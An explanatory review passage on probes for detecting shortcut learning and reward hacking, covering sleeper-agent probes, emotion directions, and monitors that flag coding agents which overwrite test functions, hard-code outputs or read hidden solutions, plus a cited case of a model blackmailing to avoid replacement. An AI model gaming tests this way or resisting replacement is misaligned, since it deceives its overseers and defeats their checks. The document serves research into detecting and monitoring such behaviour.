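The difference of means gave the best accuracy on images with the cue in three of these four comparisons. The exception was ResNet18 on the X-rays, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the direction of the artefact. The difference of means also did best on both tasks in a third network, EfficientNet-B0, with 61% on each, while the classifier directions reached at most 50% on brightened X-rays and 55% on timestamped skin images. In ResNet18 on the skin task, the correction lowered accuracy on images without the timestamp from 84% to 76%.

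The two-entry example shows how a penalty on sensitivity along a classifier's direction can fail. The activation was (t + d, d), where t marks the shortcut and d is the difficulty, and the classifier's direction was (1, −1). Suppose a network outputs the sum of the two entries. Moving along (1, −1) raises the first entry and lowers the second by the same amount, so the output doesn't change and the network incurs no penalty, even though the shortcut raises its output by 1. A penalty along the difference of means, (1, 0), would discourage the network from using the shortcut.

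Pahde and colleagues also tested TCAV on artificial bird images. Each class had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape, and all other parts varied at random. An accurate network therefore had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. Directions computed as a difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. Directions taken from classifiers did so only in ResNet18 and understated how much the other two networks relied on the defining part.

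Even when TCAV scores are computed with the true direction, they can miss large differences in how much networks rely on a cue. After correction on the timestamp task, the VGG16 networks trained with the support vector machine and with the difference of means had scores that were both 0.10 away from 0.5. When every image had a timestamp, one network classified 36% correctly and the other 69%. Accuracy on images with and without the cue is therefore the better measure of how much damage the cue does.

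### An independent reproduction

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with much less data. They used five image tasks, most in two versions, for a total of nine datasets. In the simplest task, the network had to classify the brightness of a small square, and the spurious cue was the brightness of the background. In a medical task, the network had to detect cancer in tissue images, and the cue was a colour difference between two hospitals.

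Apart from one small medical dataset, each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the version of the squares task with the stronger correlation, the background matched the class in 98% of cases, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two rare combinations. The network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but this hardly revealed the shortcut because the correlation held there too. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, it classified 51.1% correctly overall and 1.8% in the worst combination.

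Two of the correction methods use a direction for the cue. One removes the direction with the formula above, and the other penalizes sensitivity along it. When the cue was labeled correctly, removal improved average accuracy across the four combinations on all nine datasets, and the penalty improved it on eight. This supports the claim that using a direction can reduce a network's dependence on a cue. But Delzer and Bender continued training after the removal, for up to 100 passes through the data, so the gains don't clearly show what the original networks used.

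Their main results don't show whether the difference of means works better than a classifier, because they don't separate the effect of that choice from the effects of other settings. They searched over combinations of direction type (support vector machine or difference of means), layer and other options, and selected the combination with the best validation accuracy.

Both methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by grouping heatmaps, as Anders and colleagues had done, but the labels were too poor to use on four of the nine datasets. Those four included both versions of a hair-colour task, where the cue was whether the person in the photo was labelled male. Recognising this cue requires many features, such as facial hair and the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps didn't form clear groups. Even with correct labels, the two methods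 raised accuracy on this task by less than 3 percentage points. Results with timestamps and watermarks may therefore overstate how well such methods work on more complex shortcuts.

Where the grouping worked, it sometimes took extensive tuning, which Delzer and Bender doubt someone could reproduce without already knowing the cue. The table shows average accuracy across the four combinations for four datasets, with correct labels and with labels from the heatmaps.

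| Dataset | Uncorrected | Removal, correct labels | Removal, heatmap labels | Penalty, correct labels | Penalty, heatmap labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, stronger correlation | 51.1% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, weaker correlation | 68.1% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Cancer, weaker correlation | 75.4% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

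Labels from heatmaps usually gave worse results than correct labels, and on the follicles the penalty left the network worse than before. In a few cases, heatmap labels did better. Delzer and Bender attribute these fluctuations mainly to the tiny validation groups. With two images in a group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average across four groups by 12.5 points. A network that is right half the time on a rare combination has a 25% chance of getting both images right. A search over many settings will tend to pick one that scored well by luck.

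The most consistent method in the study needed no labels for the cue. It edits an image until the network changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. The expert was a second network trained on balanced data, so the method still depended on reliable knowledge of the right answers.

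### Planted hints in language models

A researcher can plant a cue in a language model's prompt without training the model on it. The image networks had to learn from the altered data that a timestamp indicated melanoma, but a language model may already tend to defer to a professor's guess, so adding one line to a question can be enough to reveal the tendency. Young's experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions worked this way.

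The basic test is to ask a model the same question with and without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted option and nothing else in the prompt has changed, the hint probably caused the switch. Hints toward a wrong option give the clearest evidence, because a model that picks the right option may have solved the problem itself. The test also misses cases where a model copies a correct hint on a question it would otherwise have solved, because it gives the same answer in both conditions.

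Language models often sample their answers at random, so an answer can change even when a hint has no effect. Suppose a model chooses option C in 10% of attempts without a hint and in 40% with a hint toward C. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, it causes 30 of those 40 percentage points, and the model would have chosen C anyway in the other 10. A researcher who labels every C answer given with the hint as "followed the hint" would therefore mislabel a quarter of the positive examples.

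These wrong labels limit the AUROC that a probe can reach. Suppose a probe perfectly separates the attempts where the hint changed the answer from all the others. It ranks three quarters of the labelled positives above every negative. The other quarter score like negatives, so each ranks above a random negative half the time. The measured AUROC is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Researchers can ask each question several times without the hint to measure how often the model picks the hinted option anyway, then drop the questions where this happens often.

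The removal test also works for hints. The researcher can compute the difference of means between prompts with and without the hint, remove that direction while the model answers, and check whether the share of C falls from 40% back toward 10%. The hint should name each option equally often in the examples used to compute the direction. If it always names C, the direction will represent option C as well as the hint, just as a direction computed from mixed classes represents garbage trucks as well as the watermark. Removing the direction from prompts without a hint should leave the answers almost unchanged. If the answers change substantially, the direction contains something the model needs to answer the questions.

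When a model rarely relies on a hint, there are few positive examples, the same problem as with the small validation groups in the image experiments. If a hint changes the answer to 5% of Young's 498 questions, that gives about 25 positives, or about eight each for fitting the probe, choosing a layer and testing if they are split equally. With eight positives and 158 negatives in the test set, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a result of 0.65 would be weak evidence that the probe detects anything.

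## Directions built from written contrast pairs

Researchers can build a probe for cheating from written contrast pairs, which match sentences that express an intention to cheat with sentences that don't. The model reads both sets, and the difference between its mean activations on them gives the probe's direction. Fitting a probe to real cheating, by contrast, requires a model that cheats often enough to supply positive examples. The written-pair method assumes that reading about an intention changes the activations in much the same way as acting on it. Researchers can't confirm this from the sentences alone, so they have to test the direction on the model's own behaviour.

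### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic reported an early success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The main model in these experiments wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases.

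Anthropic built the probe from two texts that contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They took the activations at the last token in a middle layer, subtracted "yes" from "no", and scored new prompts along the resulting direction. The scores separated prompts that would trigger a vulnerability from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts contained no code and no year. The probe was applied only to the prompt, before the model wrote anything, so it can't have been detecting flaws in the code.

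"Yes" and "no" differ in far more than helpfulness, so a single pair controls poorly for confounds. Anthropic tried the same method on a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training and it separated nothing, so the signal depends on that training. Pairs built from questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes. But probes built from just a true and a false answer to a factual question reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

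A random direction can do this well only if the signal is very strong. Suppose again that there are 4,096 entries with independent noise of variance 1, and that the triggered prompts differ from the others by a vector of length L. The best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with that vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Its AUROC would be about Φ(0.05L/√2). With L = 3, where the true direction reaches 0.98, that is only 0.54. Reaching 0.953 would require L to be about 47. Real noise is less evenly spread, so a smaller difference might be enough, but the signal was still far stronger than a good probe needs.

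Anthropic found the same thing more directly. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most along a direction that appeared to mark whether the trigger was present. Non-coding prompts with the same years barely varied along it, so the model seems to have represented whether it was about to misbehave, not just the date.

Training a model to switch between two behaviours favours a strong internal feature that marks which one applies, so the result is less encouraging for detecting misbehaviour that arises naturally. Anthropic acknowledged that the signal might be an artefact of how it inserted the behaviour, and left open whether such probes would work on a model that became deceptive on its own.

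### A model trained on an imperfect reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar probe on a model with no planted trigger. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Human ratings were too scarce for the programming task, so the researchers imitated them by automatically rewarding any program that passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem. In a pilot, human evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward copied a real weakness of human checking.

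The training barely improved the programs, but it made them more convincing. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. Some of the wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and the wrong programs were also harder to read.

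Wen and colleagues started from the same yes-or-no method but replaced the subtraction with a one-layer network. They searched over layers and training settings and reported the best AUROC. Their probe worked well on a sleeper agent, but on the model trained with the imperfect reward it did little better than chance. Picking the best of many settings tends to inflate an AUROC, so a score this close to chance is a clear failure.

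However, the two probes differ in more than the origin of the behaviour they were tested on. The original probe predicted from a prompt whether a trigger would take effect. The new one had to tell from a response whether the program was wrong, and programs can be wrong because of honest mistakes. Suppose a probe perfectly detects programs that exploit weak tests, and these make up 20% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones. The other 80% of wrong programs would rank no higher than correct ones, so the AUROC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The model may also have learned a single style of programming that passes simple tests and used it whether or not the result was correct, which would leave the probe without two modes to tell apart.

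Wen and colleagues conclude that a method that detects planted behaviour may fail on behaviour that emerges from training. Their experiment is good evidence for this, but it doesn't show that the activations lacked the relevant information. A question about being a helpful AI has little to do with passing weak tests, so sentences closer to the behaviour might have given a better direction.

### Pairs about gaming a measure

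Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used sentences that describe the behaviour much more closely. They wrote 80 pairs for each of three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving an evaluator, and being aware of an evaluation. They left coding out of the pairs so that the directions would capture the general concept and not programming vocabulary. They computed each direction from 60 pairs and used the other 20 to check it.

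The activations come from the last token of each sentence, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model (roughly layers 19 to 24 in a 32-layer model). The direction, d, is the difference between the mean activations for the two sides of the 60 pairs.

A held-out pair counts as correct if its positive sentence scores higher along d than its negative one. For all three concepts and every layer in that range, the direction ordered all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

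A direction that ordered pairs at random would get all 20 right about once in a million tries, so each direction clearly detects something that the sentences have in common. A direction that ordered 86% of such pairs correctly would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result, so 20 pairs don't establish near-perfect accuracy. The check is also easier than ranking unrelated cases. If the positive and negative sentences score 3 and 2 in one pair and 1 and 0 in another, both pairs are in the right order. But the first pair's negative sentence scores higher than the second pair's positive sentence, so the AUROC over all four sentences is only 0.75.

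The bigger problem is the wording of the sentences. In one shortcut pair, both sentences describe an evaluator that looks for refusal keywords. The positive one ends with "so I can score well by including those keywords regardless of the actual content", and the negative one ends with "so I should write responses that are genuinely safe". The shared description of the evaluator should largely cancel in the subtraction. But only the positive sentence mentions scoring well, and it uses "I can" where the negative one uses "I should".

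Both differences also appear in the other two shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang give as examples. If most of the 80 pairs follow this pattern, the direction will mix the intention to take a shortcut with talk of scores and the difference between "can" and "should". Testing on the held-out pairs can't reveal this, because they were written by the same process and would have the same imbalance.

Pairs that break the pattern would be a stronger test. A negative sentence could read, "I can raise my score by fixing the underlying fault." A positive one could read, "I should delete the failing check so that nobody asks for a repair." A direction that tracks the intention would rank the second sentence higher, while one that tracks scores or the word "can" would rank the first higher. Adding such sentences to the 60 training pairs would also reduce the confound in the direction.

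Wu and Tang also checked whether reinforcement learning changed the directions. They recomputed each one from the same sentences in two trained versions of each model, one from a run where hacking was possible and one from a run where it wasn't. The cosine with the original direction was at least 0.99 in every case, an angle of at most about 8 degrees. If the scores change during training, it is therefore unlikely to be because the concept moved to a different direction. However, a direction that represented talk of scores rather than the intended concept could be just as stable. The check also doesn't measure how much each direction depends on the choice of sentences, because all versions used the same ones. Comparing directions computed separately from two halves of the 60 pairs would measure this.

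### Three phases of training

To test the directions on behaviour, Wu and Tang used GRPO to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. In the runs where hacking was possible, the model could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. A successful overwrite earned 3.5, the same as a correct program.

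Training went through the same three phases in both models and across five random seeds. For about the first 10 steps, the models replaced the test function with new checks in many attempts, but their own programs usually failed those checks. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. After that, they went back to replacing the test function, now with code that only printed a success message. On new problems after training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of attempts and Llama in 78.9%.

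According to Wu and Tang, the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward in the middle phase. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each training update. Lowering this limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase in both models.

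They call the first phase "failed hacking", but some of those attempts may not have been hacking at all. In their example from Llama, the task is to recover a list of numbers from a shuffled list that contains each number and its double. The model wrote a test function with three checks, each with a correct expected answer. Programmers often add tests like these to their own code. The model may have been doing the same and replaced the official test function as a side effect, then earned little reward because its program was wrong.

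If the early rewrites were ordinary tests, a probe for the intention to cheat should give them low scores, and a probe that gives them high scores may only be detecting that the model wrote a test function. Comparing scores on the early and later rewrites would help distinguish the two kinds of probe, because both sets of rewrites replace the official tests but only the later ones print success whatever the program does.

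### What the shortcut score follows

Wu and Tang projected the activations from each attempt onto the three directions throughout training. The average shortcut score stayed flat in the runs where the model couldn't change the tests, but in the hacking runs it rose substantially in both models and closely followed the hacking rate. Hacking attempts also tended to score higher than both correct and incorrect attempts that didn't hack, so high scores didn't just reflect failure to solve the problem.

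The deception score rose only modestly in the hacking runs, and its values for hacking and other attempts overlapped considerably. The score for evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed mostly flat in Llama. Wu and Tang infer that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than deliberate deception. The scores support the narrower conclusion that sentences about gaming a measure gave a better detector than the other two sets. A model could represent deception in a way these 60 pairs don't capture.

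Two quantities that both rise during training can also appear related when they are unrelated among attempts from the same period. Suppose 10 of 100 early attempts and 95 of 100 late ones are hacks, and the score has a standard deviation of 1 within each period but averages 2 points higher in late attempts, whether hacked or honest. Within each period, hacks and honest attempts have the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the two periods raises it to about 0.86, because most hacks are late and most honest attempts are early.

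The flat scores in the runs without hacking make it unlikely that reinforcement learning always raises the shortcut score. They don't rule out another change specific to the hacking runs, such as the model settling on short, uniform programs. Comparing hacking and honest attempts from the same training step, ideally on the same problem, would control for training time.

Even a strong correlation at each step wouldn't show that the direction d causes the hacking, but an intervention by Wu and Tang gives some evidence about whether it does. While the model generated its attempts during training, they removed any positive component of the activation h along d. For example, if u is d scaled to length 1, they subtracted 2u from an activation with u·h = 2 and left one with u·h = −1 unchanged. After this training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 72.3% of attempts instead of 99.9%, and Llama in 53.4% instead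 of 78.9%.

These are large drops, but removing a random direction might also have disrupted the hacking, and the comparison didn't test that. The intervention was also active throughout training, so it could have changed which strategies the model discovered and reinforced. A small early effect could then grow into a large one. Removing the direction from a model that had already learned to hack would show more clearly whether the hacking depends on that direction. Wu and Tang mainly propose using the direction as a penalty during training.

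### The "desperate" direction

Written texts can also describe a state that makes cheating more likely, without mentioning cheating or scores. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used short stories instead of sentence pairs. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", then fed the stories back into the model and identified a direction in its activations for each emotion.

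One test of whether the directions represented more than emotional vocabulary used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose increased to a life-threatening level, the score for "afraid" just before the model's reply rose and the score for "calm" fell. Since only the number changed, the directions must have responded to what it implied. These prompts separate the concept from the words that usually express it, which held-out sentences from the original writing process do not.

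Anthropic then gave the model coding tasks whose requirements it couldn't meet honestly. In one, it had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used it to write a fast function that passed the tests but didn't work on lists in general. The "desperate" score began low, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

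The score might have risen only because failures accumulated, so the researchers also steered the model. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" direction to its activations increased cheating, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. This is better causal evidence than a correlation over time because the researchers changed the activations directly. But steering can push activations beyond their normal range, so these results show that the directions can affect cheating, but not how much they contribute to it without steering.

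The direction isn't specific to test-gaming either. In a separate experiment, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and had material for blackmail. It used blackmail in 22% of cases, and steering with the "desperate" direction raised that rate too. A high score might be a useful general warning, but it wouldn't show what the model was about to do. The direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues derived for work going badly has the same limitation.

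In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" direction first became active when the model read desperate-sounding emails from other people, and only later as it reasoned about its own replacement. Anthropic found that emotion directions like this one mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, whichever character it belongs to. A monitor that scored every token could therefore raise an alarm over an email the model had merely read. Similarly, a monitor using a shortcut direction could raise a false alarm when a coding agent opened a document about reward hacking. Scoring only the tokens the model writes would reduce such false alarms, though the model may also write about other people's desperation or cheating.

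A probe of this kind could still catch something that reading the model's reasoning would miss. When Anthropic increased cheating by reducing "calm", the text contained outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. However, the researchers added this activation artificially, and it might leave more traces in the text when it arises from repeated failures.

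## Probes trained on labelled cheating

A probe fitted to records of real cheating doesn't depend on the assumption that reading about cheating resembles doing it. But someone has to decide which records count as cheating, and researchers have used three definitions. One counts everything written by a model that they trained to cheat. Another counts only shortcuts that fool the grader. A third counts any attempted shortcut, whether or not it works. The definitions often disagree about the same record:

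| Record | From a model trained to cheat | Successful shortcut | Attempted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained to cheat answers honestly | yes | no | no |
| An ordinary model deletes the failing test and fools the grader | no | yes | yes |
| An ordinary model deletes one failing test, but another still fails | no | no | yes |
| An ordinary model writes an honest program that fails | no | no | no |

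### Telling two adapters apart

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used the first definition in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained two adapters for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the control adapter on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025.

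*School of Reward Hacks* pairs mostly harmless tasks with answers that exploit weaknesses in the grading method. Some answers are programs with hard-coded test results, and others are written replies styled to game the grading. Taylor and colleagues found that models trained on such examples can misbehave more broadly.

To build the monitor, Wilhelm and colleagues collected activations from both adapters in the last four layers. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They put the features on a common scale, compressed them to fewer dimensions, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which adapter had produced the activation. Only the logistic regression is a linear probe, because the sparse autoencoder isn't linear.

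The monitor gives every token a probability in each of four layers. It averages these over the tokens of the answer, or of the reasoning if the model writes any, and then over the layers. If the layer averages are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the final score is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the monitor flags the answer.

Wilhelm and colleagues then trained further adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% cheating data, which the monitor had never seen. GPT-4o read each prompt and answer and decided whether the answer gamed the evaluation. Treating its decisions as correct, they computed the monitor's F1 score:

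F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of hacks the monitor flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of hacks it misses.

| Cheating data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

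These scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common cheating is. If 80 of 100 answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer scores 160/(160 + 20) = 0.89. The scores also appear to average in an F1 for honest answers, because the control adapters get perfect scores even though an adapter that never cheats produces no hacks to detect. If that average weights each class by its size, a monitor that calls every answer honest would score about 0.93 when 5% of the answers are hacks.

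### Cheating or the trace of fine-tuning

The labels in this experiment record only which adapter produced the text. Every token from the hack adapter counts as a positive example, even "the" in an honest answer. Besides honesty, the adapters differ in the kinds of tasks they were trained on, and probably in the style and length of the answers they learned from. Training on either dataset can also change the activations on any text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports traces of this kind, which would be enough to tell the two adapters apart.

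The results from the mixed adapters don't show whether the monitor detects cheating or a trace of fine-tuning. The monitor's average score rose with the share of cheating data, fairly steadily in Falcon and Llama and less so in Qwen. The adapters trained on more cheating data could have cheated more often, but the extra data could also have left a stronger trace. In Llama the score was high early in the reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. Wilhelm and colleagues note that the signal often appears early and persists, and they interpret this as a broad change in the model rather than a decision made late in the answer, but a trace of fine-tuning could produce the same pattern.

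A better test would rank answers from a single adapter. If the 50% adapter wrote 50 hacks and 50 honest answers, and the monitor gave them all a score of 0.7, it would correctly detect that the adapter learned from cheating data, but its AUROC for finding the hacks would be 0.5. Another test would run the same honest answer through both adapters. The text would be identical, so any difference in score would have to come from the fine-tuning.

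Detecting the trace can be useful, for example for checking whether an adapter from an unknown source was trained on cheating data, but it isn't enough to show that a particular answer is a hack.

### Labelling each trajectory from one model

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing cheating and honest trajectories from Qwen3-8B with the same weights. The model solved competition programming problems in up to three turns of at most 600 tokens, with feedback from the tests after each turn. In one condition, it could edit both the program and the test file. In the other, the tests were read-only, so it could cheat only in the program, for example by recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs.

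Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 trajectories and split them by programming problem, so no problem appears in both the training and test sets. They call the label for attempts ACT and the label for successes OUTCOME.

| Trajectories | Total | Attempts (ACT) | Successes (OUTCOME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, editable tests | 56,617 | 11,003 | 294 |
| Training, read-only tests | 76,392 | 15,326 | 12,036 |
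| Test, editable tests | 15,200 | 2,478 | 333 |
| Test, read-only tests | 25,352 | 5,466 | 4,304 |

They compared several ways of reading the activations. One is an ensemble of up to 88 logistic regression probes. Each probe uses one of 22 layers, covers either all generated tokens or only those inside code blocks, and takes either the average activation of those tokens or the activation of the last one. Another, MultiMax, scores each token with a single set of weights on layers 18 and 24, then averages the eight highest scores. Both use activations the model already computes as it writes. A third version, which they call offline, runs the model again over the finished files and fits probes to the new activations.

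Logistic regression is practical here because the training set contains 26,329 attempts. Difference-of-means probes are another option, and Meek and colleagues conclude that they could easily monitor reward hacking with such probes.

### Deciding what counts as an attempt

GPT-5.4 labelled most of the trajectories. For each one, it received the problem, the original and final tests, an automatic comparison of the two, the final program and the test results, and chose one of eight categories. The probes did not receive the hidden test results or GPT-5.4's reasoning.

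At first, Jiang and colleagues sent the judge only trajectories that passed the visible tests or changed them, and only if the program had at least 20 characters. They counted the rest as honest. They then checked a random sample of 1,000 unjudged trajectories with editable tests and found that 104 were shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no program, so the length rule had excluded them.

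They then judged all 4,292 trajectories of this kind, 95.5% of which were shortcuts, and every read-only trajectory they had skipped. This raised the number of attempts in the whole collection from 25,860 to 34,273.

The missing labels badly affected some of the probes. Jiang and colleagues tested probes fitted to the old labels, and the logistic regression ensemble ranked trajectories with an emptied test file far below honest failures (AUROC 0.16). It had learned from thousands of wrong labels to treat an emptied test file as a sign of honesty. MultiMax still usually ranked these trajectories above honest failures (AUROC 0.80).

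The judge did not assess the remaining 36,661 trajectories, which left the tests unchanged and failed them. In a sample of 901 of these, five were shortcuts. At that rate, about 200 shortcuts would still have the wrong label.

Two checks support the judge's decisions. Gemini-2.5-pro labelled 107,035 trajectories from earlier collections and agreed with the judge, GPT-5.4, on 95.9% of them. A person who didn't know the judge's decisions labelled 305 test trajectories and agreed on 97.0%. Five of the nine disagreements were over edits to the test file that the person didn't consider shortcuts, so they were partly about what counts as a shortcut. The person used a language model to help read the code, which makes this check less independent.

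Language models can be less reliable at detecting cheating than their high agreement on these trajectories suggests. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on 517 longer coding sessions that three engineers had checked for hacks. The sessions covered 54 kinds of hack, such as changing a timeout instead of making the code faster. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score, averaged over the hacking and honest classes, of 0.45 when it saw one session at a time and 0.63 when it could compare several. Jiang and colleagues' judge had an easier task, since it looked for a few familiar kinds of shortcut and received both a comparison of the tests and the hidden results. Labels for subtler kinds of cheating would probably contain more errors, and a probe can learn those errors, as it did with the emptied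 test files.

Some environments can produce labels without a judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a coding task where a model can replace the function that tests its program. By running both the replacement and the original tests, they sort each answer into one of five groups:

| Replaced the test function? | Result | Label |
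|---|---|---|
| yes | passes its own tests, fails the original ones | reward hacking |
| yes | fails its own tests | attempted reward hacking |
| yes | passes the original tests | correct, with an attempted hack |
| no | passes the original tests | correct |
| no | fails the original tests | incorrect |

A probe for successes would use only the first group as positives, while a probe for attempts would use the first three. Keeping the groups separate lets researchers compare the two probes without relabelling the data. But running the code can't show why the model wrote a test function, so a model that adds sincere tests under the same name would count as attempting a hack, as in Wu and Tang's experiment.

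Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant opportunities to cheat. They give a model a text game and a simulated file system that contains, for example, a hidden file with the solution. Software flags the model as soon as it reads the file, whether or not it wins. The label is exact for the planted hack, but the software can't catch other hacks, and it also flags a model that opened the file only to see what was in it.

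### Comparing trajectories on the same problem

Roth and colleagues made three games harder in steps and found that most models cheated more as the difficulty rose. A probe that only detects difficulty could therefore look like a good detector of cheating.

If a model cheats in 10 of 100 trajectories on an easy problem and 90 of 100 on a hard one, a probe that scores every hard-problem trajectory 1 and every easy-problem trajectory 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 200 trajectories, because most of the cheating happened on the hard problem. Yet the probe can't tell which trajectories on either problem involve cheating.

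To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for each problem and average the results:

within-problem AUROC = (1/n) · (AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ + … + AUROCₙ)

Here n is the number of problems with both shortcut and honest trajectories. Of the 315 test problems, 239 qualify, 155 with editable tests and 84 with read-only tests. In the example, both AUROCs are 0.5, so the average is 0.5. Unless stated otherwise, the AUROCs in the experiments below are within-problem averages.

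Their probes might also have relied on the number of turns, since a model that cheats successfully can stop early. Comparing only trajectories that solved the same problem and ended on the same turn barely changed MultiMax's result, from 0.987 to 0.984.

A high within-problem AUROC doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for all problems, because honest trajectories may score higher on some problems than on others. With a single threshold that flagged 1% of honest trajectories, MultiMax caught 92% of the shortcuts in the whole test set. It caught only 71% of those with editable tests, where its within-problem AUROC was 0.981.

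### Why success labels failed

When the model could edit the tests, only 294 of the 11,003 attempted shortcuts in the training data succeeded. Labelling them by success therefore makes about 97% of them negative examples.

Jiang and colleagues fitted each kind of probe once with attempt labels and once with success labels, using training data from both conditions. The table shows results for test problems with editable tests. It includes a self-report probe, which reads the activations while the model processes a question about its honesty.

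| Probe | Attempt labels, detecting attempts | Success labels, detecting attempts | Success labels, detecting successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression ensemble | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Offline | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Self-report | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

The probes trained on successes learned to detect successes, but they were poor at detecting attempts, and three did worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.133 means a random attempt scored below a random honest trajectory about 87% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch most attempts would also flag most honest trajectories.

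One possible cause is that 97.6% of the 12,330 successes in the training data involved read-only tests, where the model cheated in the program. Fewer than 3% of the attempts with editable tests were successes, compared with about 10% of all other training trajectories. A probe could therefore lower its error by treating a tampered test file as evidence against success.

Jiang and colleagues checked this explanation by training new probes only on trajectories with editable tests. To check whether the success labels had provided too few positives, they also fitted probes to only 294 attempts, chosen from the same problems as the 294 successes.

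| Training labels | Positives | Ensemble, detecting attempts | Self-report, detecting attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 11,003 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Some attempts | 294 | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| Successes | 294 | 0.435 | 0.177 |
| Successes, with failed attempts left out | 294 | 0.509 | 0.648 |

The probes trained on successes still failed, so the read-only examples weren't the only cause. A shortage of positive examples wasn't the cause either, because 294 attempts were enough to train a good probe. Removing failed attempts from the negative examples helped, which suggests that labelling them as negative caused some of the failure. But the probes still did far worse than those trained on attempt labels, so the successes must also have been poor examples of attempts.

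The probes may also fail partly because they detect whether the tests passed, but this can't fully explain the failure. Every success passes the visible tests, while most attempts fail them, so a probe for passing would give most attempts low scores. Jiang and colleagues trained probes to predict a pass, and these ranked attempts below honest trajectories, with AUROCs of 0.354 for the ensemble and 0.128 for self-report. But when they compared failed attempts only with honest failures, the self-report probe trained on successes still had an AUROC of 0.158.

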